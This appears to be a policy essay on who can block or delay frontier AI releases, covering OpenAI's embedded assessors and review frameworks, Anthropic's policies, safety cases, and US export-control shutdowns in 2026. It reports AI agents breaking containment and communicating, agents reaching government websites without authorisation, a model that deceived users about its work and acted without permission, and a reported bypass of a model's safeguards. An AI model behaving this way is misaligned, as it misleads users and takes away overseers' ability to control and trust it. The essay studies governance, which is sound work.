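In the weeks before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff made several decisions that a safety reviewer would probably have wanted to know about. Not For Private Gain reconstructs them, largely from OpenAI's later disclosures. One team noticed as early as May that supposedly isolated AI agents were communicating, but did not understand why it mattered. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to a test of hacking ability and advised that stopping it "was not required". After a server crashed on 4 July, the company patched it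 and resumed testing on 7 July, a few days before the break-in.

None of these was a decision to release a model, and even under a rule that covers internal deployment, someone could argue that a test doesn't count as internal deployment. As far as the public knows, the people deciding whether to continue were the same people who knew what had gone wrong.

It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier failures to contain OpenAI's models, or whether the committee played any part before July. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation, but Not For Private Gain calls on the company to disclose what it told the committee as each incident came to light, and what the committee did. California Attorney General Bonta alleges that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

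OpenAI has acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on the tests involved. A committee that asked for the monitors' findings in June would have received nothing useful and might have taken the lack of warnings as reassurance.

Outside investigators later had the opposite problem. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine its internal records. Three researchers were initially given two days on site and eventually got six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and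 reliability than human researchers". Full access is less useful to reviewers who lack the time or staff to read the material.

### Who runs the tests, and who decides when to stop

The developer usually tests its own model or chooses who else will. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic launched, says developers may arrange outside assessments at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. This discretion lets a developer use scarce experts where they are most useful, but it also lets the developer decide which questions those experts cannot investigate.

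Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, it deliberately retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and METR (2025) reviewed the method. METR made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. The results came early enough that they could still affect the release, which could not be undone. But OpenAI gave METR guidelines on which recommendations were in scope, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish an account of the review.

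Outsiders may also test a model that differs from the one customers get. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent evaluations on "early model checkpoints" (versions saved during development). Early access leaves more time to fix problems, but later training can change the model's behaviour. A reviewer needs to know which version each result describes and whether anyone repeated the important tests on the final version.

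Test results can also arrive too late to affect the release decision. In 2024, three anonymous OpenAI employees told the Washington Post that the company had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to meet a May launch date. One said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe (Ayag, *GPT-4o launched with rushed safety tests, OpenAI employees say*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners", though she acknowledged the process had been stressful for staff.

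A developer that tests honestly and shares every result can still shape the decision by choosing when to stop testing. Henry and Ottaviani (2019) study this in *Research and the Approval Process* and apply their model to drug approval. In the model, one party pays for research and wants approval, an evaluator decides whether to grant it, and both see the results as they come in.

Suppose a reviewer initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model four times as bad as releasing a safe one is good. She will approve the model once she is at least 80 per cent sure that it is safe, because at 80 per cent the expected benefit of release equals the expected harm. If testing costs nothing, the developer will keep testing until the evidence brings her to exactly 80 per cent, then submit the model at once.

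Out of 200 such models, 100 are safe, and all of these eventually reach that level. So do 25 of the 100 unsafe ones, through a lucky run of results. The reviewer therefore approves 125 models, a fifth of them unsafe. On her own scale, she gains 100 points from the safe models and loses 100 from the unsafe ones, so she does no better than if she had refused them all. This happens when the developer gives her only the minimum access and evidence she will accept.

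The reviewer does much better if she can commit to a higher standard. If she requires 95 per cent, only about five of the unsafe models get through, and her gain rises from nothing to about 79 points. As with access, a written rule could make that standard credible, and so could a right to order more tests at the developer's expense. The SSC's requests for more data may work this way.

When testing is expensive, a developer facing a very high standard of evidence may abandon a safe model before testing can show that it is safe. Henry and Ottaviani conclude that when research is expensive enough, giving authority to the researcher produces the greatest combined benefit to the researcher and the evaluator. For frontier models, that conclusion holds only if the evaluator's interests include those of everyone else the model might harm, and a company's own reviewer may not weigh them fully.

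### OpenAI's embedded assessors

The four assessors named by OpenAI in November 2026 could weaken OpenAI's control of the evidence if they chose their own questions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's agreements with the assessors and linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord. The blogger thezvi quotes much of what OpenAI and the assessors have said about the terms.

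| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the employees it may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | The first assessment covers only that training run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models in internal use only |
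| Goodfire | Training runs, using tools that analyse a model's inner workings | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule protects against errors and gossip, but some of the most useful things an employee might say are also the hardest for an outsider to prove.

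METR may set its own priorities within the agreed training run. OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. A wider study of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement.

The most detailed terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff start in early December and have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only. OpenAI must approve each person, and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

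OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the published report, but the SSC will receive the complete version. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the SSC, and can raise concerns with the SSC directly.

Transluce's terms include no power to block or delay a release, and nothing in the accounts of the other three agreements suggests one. The direct channel to the SSC may therefore be the most important provision in any of them, because the committee can stop a launch but has no known staff of its own to study a model. For example, if Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss a dangerous kind of deception, the committee can refuse to accept those tests as evidence. It is unclear how often this will help, because the pilot is not tied to any particular launch and only a proposed follow-up in 2027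 would cover how test results inform release decisions.

### The dispute over access

Critics object mainly that OpenAI retains too much control over what the assessors can find. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, in a report carried by WXPR as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None has access to Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argued that interviews help assessors find their blind spots, which is difficult when OpenAI chooses who speaks.

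Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, makes a similar case and adds that the terms differ greatly between assessors. thezvi objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This gap seems more serious for release decisions, because an assessor could examine a model thoroughly without learning that managers had skipped a required review.

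OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. The reply is reasonable for a pilot, but in it OpenAI doesn't explain why Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

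OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in early October adds to the critics' doubts. Korbak had been the technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face incident. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI said it fired the three for violating clear policies on sensitive information and that it remained committed to outside evaluators, KJZZ reports.

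Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI's account is right, other employees may now hesitate to tell an assessor about a problem, and the three say this has happened among their former colleagues. A rule that protects employees who start unapproved conversations about safety risks would help more than one that protects approved conversations.

### Anthropic's wider access

Anthropic has gone further in letting outsiders choose what to investigate. On 15 October 2026 it announced that six METR employees would work in its offices with company laptops, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools much like those available to Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants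 six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic cannot block METR's publications and may request removals only in narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

METR is the only organisation with this access. Anthropic's scheme has two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need the company's consent to publish. The reported terms give no evaluator a veto, as at OpenAI.

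METR's November study of Anthropic helps show how redactions work, although it was separate from this arrangement and began before it. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the danger.

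McCandlish has a point, since a report on accelerating AI research could itself accelerate it. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement where they can't see its reasons. This is less of a problem for a reviewer inside the company, who can read the full version. A company could therefore redact a public report heavily and still give its safety committee everything, as OpenAI has agreed to do with Transluce's.

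### When information is worth more than a veto

An uninformed reviewer with a veto can do little except approve everything or refuse everything. Suppose again that she scores each safe release as +1 and each unsafe release as −4. There are 100 models, and she knows only what share of them is safe. An outside assessor has no veto but has a test that catches three quarters of unsafe models and never fails a safe one. A developer that heeds the test holds back the models that fail. The table shows the reviewer's score.

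| Safe models out of 100 | Veto without evidence | Test without a veto, developer heeds it | Test without a veto, developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| 70 | 0 | 40 | −50 |

When 90 models are safe, the reviewer has no reason to refuse any particular one, so her veto changes nothing. The test is worth more than her veto if there is any chance that the developer will act on a failure. When only 70 are safe, she refuses them all and scores zero, whereas she would lose 50 if the developer launched everything. The test is then worth more than her veto only if the developer acts on a failure more than five times in nine (about 56 per cent).

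A reviewer with both the test and the veto would score 80 or 40, the same as if the developer always acted on the test results. The veto therefore matters most when she expects managers to launch despite bad results. If they would hold the model back anyway, she should work on improving the tests and making sure someone sees the results before the launch.

Publishing a warning can sometimes substitute for a veto. Managers who would ignore a private warning may respond to one that customers, prosecutors or their own directors can read. But this works only if the warning appears before the launch decision, and so far embedded assessors have timed their reports to their own schedules rather than to launch dates.

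A reviewer can also use a veto to get information. If she knows that a test result is missing, she can withhold consent until she receives it, which puts her in a stronger position than an assessor who only has a right to ask. The veto doesn't help with problems she has never heard of or launches that are never submitted to her, as in the reported test on Bing users in India. To learn about those, she would need another source, such as an employee willing to tell her or an assessor free to look for them.

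## Who can overrule the reviewer inside a company

A manager may be able to launch a model against a reviewer's advice, even if the reviewer has seen all the evidence. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates has this power.

### Advice that management can reject

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, staff give the Safety Advisory Group a Capabilities Report with the results of tests for dangerous abilities. If a model is dangerous enough to need special protection, they also submit a Safeguards Report, which explains how the launch could lead to severe harm and what would prevent it. The group can recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest others. Its recommendation goes to the chief executive or his delegate, who accepts any remaining risk and decides whether to launch.

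The group can't block a launch by withholding its opinion. Leadership may decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

The group's chair makes any final decision the group needs, and its recommendation does not require a majority vote. OpenAI's leadership appoints the chair and the other members. A chair who favoured a launch could apparently recommend it even if every other member objected.

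The group has more authority over the process than over the result. It approves the accounts of how a model might cause severe harm and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. It can therefore force managers to test a model they would rather treat as a minor update. It can also seek an independent expert's opinion on the evidence.

The board can reverse management's decision or "mandate a revised course of action". This goes beyond a veto because the directors can choose what happens instead. But management's decision stands if the board does nothing. Under an approval right like the one OpenAI's safety committee obtained in 2025, the model would stay unreleased until the committee acted. The board also can't undo a release by reversing the decision once the model's weights are public.

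An override would at least leave some record inside the company. OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. The company also promises to publish its reasons for major launches, but it does not promise to disclose that leadership rejected the group's advice.

### From a score to a judgement

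OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, gave management less discretion. The company rated each model's risk on four levels and could deploy only those that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). The board could veto release decisions.

The 2025 version dropped the two lowest levels. OpenAI may now deploy a model with "high" capability if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company explained that rerunning capability tests on a model with safeguards was a flawed way to judge the safeguards. That is a reasonable technical point, since a filter can fail in ways such a test would miss. But a reviewer can no longer point to a score that rules out a launch and must instead persuade the chief executive that the safeguards are too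 weak.

OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 and said that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Under the newer document, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it must record why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable changes could undermine that conclusion. OpenAI refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides, so the chief executive still determines what is acceptable.

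OpenAI's November 2026 account of its practices describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before external release. The company says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's safety committee.

| | *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | OpenAI's account, November 2026 |
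|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends? | The Safety Advisory Group | The group, with outside experts where "available and appropriate" | The group "may" review determinations |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or his delegate | The same | OpenAI, after a safety review at each stage |
| Who can reverse the decision? | The board | The same | The safety committee may oversee it |
| What if the group is silent? | Leadership can decide without it | A launch still needs a written justification | A launch still needs a safety review |
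| Who can change the rule? | Leadership, after the group makes a recommendation | The group or senior executives propose changes, and the legal department runs the process | OpenAI, since this is a description of its practice |

Taken literally, "may" means that the safety review is required but the group's involvement is optional. Under the 2025 framework, the group was responsible for reviewing every deployment the framework covered. The new wording could be loose, or it could mean that minor decisions no longer go to the group. The promised rewrite of the *Preparedness Framework* should settle this, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it as of mid-November 2026.

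### Who interprets the rule, and who rewrites it

Managers may not need to overrule a reviewer if they can decide what the rule means. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classed as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing it without the safeguards that OpenAI's safety framework required against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI replied that these were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company believed this model couldn't, and cited its Safety Advisory Group's judgement.

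OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous, but the critics' reading seems closer to the text. The framework mentions long-range autonomy when it describes the cyber risk, but its separate list of safeguards for a model with "high" cyber capability includes protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use, without making autonomy a condition. The episode also shows how an advisory group can strengthen management's position, since the company can publicly cite the group's expertise when the group agrees with a launch, but can also launch without its agreement.

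California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and they may face penalties if they don't. But each company writes its own framework, so it can legally change a rule it finds inconvenient. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and communicate honestly about it.

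At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework*, and leadership then decides. Material changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework* go to the board's safety committee "for oversight", but OpenAI doesn't say that the committee must approve them. The company will publish its reasons within 30 days of making a change, so it could launch a model under the new rule before explaining it.

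OpenAI began its current rewrite of its safety framework just as one of the framework's strictest rules became relevant. The 2025 version requires the company to halt further development of a model with "critical" hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026 it concluded that Astra might already have reached it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company paused work on Astra and said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. It released Astra the following month.

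The pause is evidence that the old rule had some effect. OpenAI also introduced stricter monitoring that summer, so it would be unfair to treat the rewrite as only a way to avoid the rule. But the managers who wanted to finish Astra were also in charge of the rule blocking it.

### Anthropic's pause commitment and other companies' rules

Anthropic has revised an even stronger commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough to proceed. If both had to agree, the officer in effect had a veto, though the officer was a member of management. The board had to approve changes to the policy, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors.

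In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

There is a serious argument for a change like this. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a company pausing alone could fall years behind without making anyone safer. If it is more careful than its rivals, its pause could leave the least careful developer in front.

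The main objection is that the promise now lapses when a competitor is close behind, which is when managers are most tempted to launch too early. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to state publicly whether its power to stop would hold if competitors continued. Anthropic's might not hold under its revised rule. The change also makes the company's other promises less reassuring, because a reviewer who relies on one can't be sure it will still apply after the next close race.

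OpenAI's 2025 framework has a narrower exception for competition. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions make it harder to use a rival's release as an excuse for weaker safeguards, although OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

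METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The policies differ on who decides whether to release a model that crosses a threshold. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework allowed general release only after an internal governance body found the argument for the model's safety adequate. Microsoft's framework from the same month left the final decision to executive officers or their delegates. At Meta, a leadership team could approve the release, ask for more tests or require further safeguards.

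Google DeepMind's rule had the clearest default, because the launch had to wait for a positive finding. But in all three companies, the people who decided worked for the developer.

### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It had improved in one respect, giving up less easily on difficult tasks.

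Jain told the Wall Street Journal, which Zvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and was not always honest with users about what it had done. It would also continue without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train the same underlying model further and use it for later versions.

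Researchers inside the company had voiced the security concerns, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). NPR, CBS News and the Journal passages that Zvi quotes all present the delay as the company's own choice, and none of them attributes it to a formal veto. The board's safety committee may still have influenced the decision, since managers who expected the committee to refuse would have had good reason to withdraw the model first.

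The decision is evidence that managers will not always launch a model, even when holding it back helps a competitor. It left Anthropic, which had just released Opus 5.5, in what Zvi called a strong position. But it is weak evidence that a company can do without an independent veto, because a model that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users.

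Suppose a launch would earn a company $10 million and do $30 million worth of harm to everyone affected. If the company bears a fifth of that harm, through lost customers and lawsuits, it loses $6 million, so a management that cares only about profit will launch. If it bears two fifths, it loses $12 million, and the same management will not launch. A reviewer who counts all the harm would refuse in both cases, but her veto changes the outcome only in the first.

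Much of the harm from GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have fallen on OpenAI's own customers, who could complain or leave. A model that helped a stranger build a biological weapon might please nearly all its customers while putting everyone else at risk. Outsiders can infer little from management's refusal in September about what it would do with a model like that.

The timing also made refusal easier. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so customers already had a recent flagship. The company had paused training of its most capable models the week before, after its agents got onto government websites without authorisation, and industry executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Refusing to release a model well ahead of its rivals, when few people were watching, would be a harder test.

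### When silence means no

A company can strengthen its reviewers by requiring managers to prove that a launch is safe, without giving the reviewers a new power to refuse it. The usual tool is a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* proposes them for company rules and government regulation of AI.

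A safety case for a chatbot might claim that no user can get useful help from it with a biological weapon. The developer would support this with evidence that the model refuses such requests, that attempts to trick it fail, and that monitors catch anyone who gets through. A reviewer can challenge each step. If one fails, the argument is incomplete and the developer delays the launch, even if the reviewer can't show that the model is dangerous.

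Whether a launch requires the reviewer's approval matters most when the reviewer says nothing. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, leadership can launch a model without hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. If a launch requires the reviewer to accept a safety case, the company can't release the model until the reviewer does so.

Whether a reviewer's silence should block a release or allow it depends on how many unexamined models are safe. Suppose again that the reviewer scores a safe release as +1 and an unsafe one as −4, and that she has time to review only six of ten proposed launches. If 90 per cent of unexamined models are safe, releasing each of the other four is worth half a point on average, so blocking them all loses two points. If only 70 per cent are safe, each release loses half a point on average, so blocking all four saves two points. With these scores, silence should block a release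 when fewer than 80 per cent of unexamined models are safe.

A company could let routine updates proceed unless someone objects, and hold back new frontier models until a reviewer accepts the case for releasing them. OpenAI's framework already makes a similar distinction. A model derived from one that fell below the "high" threshold ordinarily needs no extra protection, unless there is reason to think it has become much more capable.

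The default also affects how managers treat the reviewer. If a release goes ahead unless she objects, a manager who wants to launch gains from sending her 500 pages the night before. Requiring her approval instead gives him a reason to provide her with clear evidence, enough staff and time to read.

OpenAI has begun to move in this direction, although its most explicit proposal concerns training rather than release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In August, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, had said that staff could not proceed with training runs until they met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents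 hacked startup*. By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as one of the processes that slow its releases.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody planned. If so, a reviewer who insists on the aviation standard might have to refuse every frontier model, and managers would soon press for exemptions. A lower standard would let some models through, but someone has to decide where to set it.

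According to Zvi, OpenAI's guidelines provide for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and for staff to record dissent by imagining how a run might go wrong. He welcomes these steps but would add the board and members of the technical staff to the approvers, so that the power to refuse is not concentrated at one level of management. His concern is justified, because a safety case does little to shift the burden of proof if the managers who want to proceed also decide whether it is convincing.

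### What a refusal costs the reviewer

Managers can lower a reviewer's standard for approving a model without changing her formal powers. Suppose she considers an unsafe release four times as bad as a safe one is good, so she approves a model once she is 80 per cent sure it is safe. If she would lose something by refusing, such as a bonus or her colleagues' goodwill, and she minds that loss half as much as she values a safe release, she will approve at 70 per cent. If management instead appoints someone who considers an unsafe release only twice as bad as a safe one is good, the standard falls to about 67 per cent, even if that person loses nothing by refusing.

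OpenAI's leadership has influence over the Safety Advisory Group because it decides whether to reappoint members when their one-year terms end. The company says this arrangement combines continuity with fresh perspectives, which is a legitimate aim. But a member who opposes a launch may later need the approval of the managers she opposed to keep her seat.

Little is publicly known about what happens to reviewers who refuse to approve a release. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October 2026, which may have made others more cautious, but the dispute was about contact with outsiders and the handling of information, not a vote against a launch. There seem to be no published figures on whether reviewers who object are less likely to be promoted or reappointed.

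Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the pay and promotion of anyone who challenges a decision should not depend on that decision going ahead. They compare the protection such a person needs to Toyota's andon cord, which any production-line worker can pull to stop the factory without fear of punishment. They would also keep challengers' names out of the public record but name anyone who overrides a warning. The manager would then bear more of the consequences of a disputed launch than the reviewer would.

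Protecting reviewers can go too far if it makes refusal always the safe choice for them. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away the sickest patients. They would therefore judge even a decision that turned out badly by whether people disclosed the evidence and answered warnings. A reviewer who approved a model for good reasons would then not have to fear punishment for a bad outcome.

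A fixed requirement can also spare the reviewer an argument with her colleagues. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power its most capable training runs need. A reviewer who demanded this monitoring for a single project would be asking one team to accept a large increase in computing power that other teams avoided. Because OpenAI made the monitoring mandatory for every such run, she no longer has to demand it.

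Publicity can make refusal easier too. Zvi praised OpenAI both for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra and for being "loud" about it. But that credit went mainly to the company, and a reviewer whose objection stays confidential gets none. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how many decisions changed after a challenge, which would show that reviewers had influence without identifying them or rewarding them just for blocking launches.

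The simplest protection might be to change who appoints the reviewers. A company could give them a single term of several years and let only the board's safety committee remove them. They would depend less on the managers whose launches they judge. But reviewers at OpenAI would still depend on directors, most of whom also sit on the board of the business launching the models.

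## How the US government has blocked and delayed releases without a licensing law

In 2026, the US government kept models made by Anthropic and OpenAI away from most of the companies' customers, even though no federal law required either company to get approval before a release.

### Mythos Preview and the executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it thought too dangerous for general access because it was so good at finding software flaws. According to a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, only a few dozen security vendors, technology companies and the US government could test it, under a programme called Project Glasswing. When Anthropic later wanted to widen access, the White House refused.

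That refusal did not rest on export controls. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), University of Minnesota law professor Alan Rozenshtein identifies an order in June as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gives several agencies 60 days to design a review of frontier models. The agencies must develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models are covered.

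Developers may then choose to ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials select the "trusted partners" who will use it early. Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", though many accounts describe them as a period before public release. The public could wait 30 days for the government's review and then longer while the partners use the model. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft had allowed the government 90 days.

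The order gives officials time to examine a model but no power to refuse its release. It doesn't specify what happens after the 30 days end, or if the testers find something alarming. Formally, the government's position is much like that of OpenAI's internal assessors, who also can't stop a launch.

One clause of the order provides that nothing in the review section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The clause applies only to that section, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including export law. Developers also can't sue to enforce the limit, because the order creates no rights against the government. According to an analysis on the legal site Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing through the order anyway, because it invokes no statute that would allow it.

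### The shutdown of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Mondaq reported that the deadline was 90 minutes. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

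The ban also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, so it covered internal use as well as the public product. Rozenshtein pointed out that this could keep some of the researchers needed to fix the problem from using the model.

Accounts of the shutdown's length differ because they use different end dates. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the controls lasted 18 days, from 12 June to 30 June, and that customers regained Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. A limited set of American organisations had regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, with the government's approval.

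The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. In his account, which Rozenshtein relays, the flaw could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and the government issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort.

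Anthropic replied that the method exposed only routine defensive work. It tested several weaker models, and all of them could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result of its own tests. But if they are right, removing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers, because they could get similar help elsewhere.

Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases, though the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to several security commitments.

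The order prohibited foreign access without a licence to a model already on the market. Anthropic then needed officials to act before it could restore its product, which put them in a strong position to ask for safeguards and future access.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department had used such letters before to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the breadth of this order was unprecedented.

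Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined its legal basis. One regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to foreign nationals from all countries. Commerce did not explain in the letter which military uses the models made possible. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

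Even if the models are controlled technology, the government must also show that a customer's access to them is an export. Export rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Giving a foreign employee a model's weights would probably count as an export. But a customer who only sends questions and receives answers never sees the weights, design or source code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

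The government could argue that access might reveal the technology indirectly, because a rival could collect enough of a model's answers to train a copy. It could also argue that some answers count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a cyberweapon. This second argument seems better suited to blocking dangerous answers than to banning every foreign user. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators doubted existing law covered it.

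Anthropic chose not to test these arguments in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive vacated, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later. No ruling appears to have been reported, and the withdrawal may have left the judge little to decide.

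### The limited release of GPT-5.6

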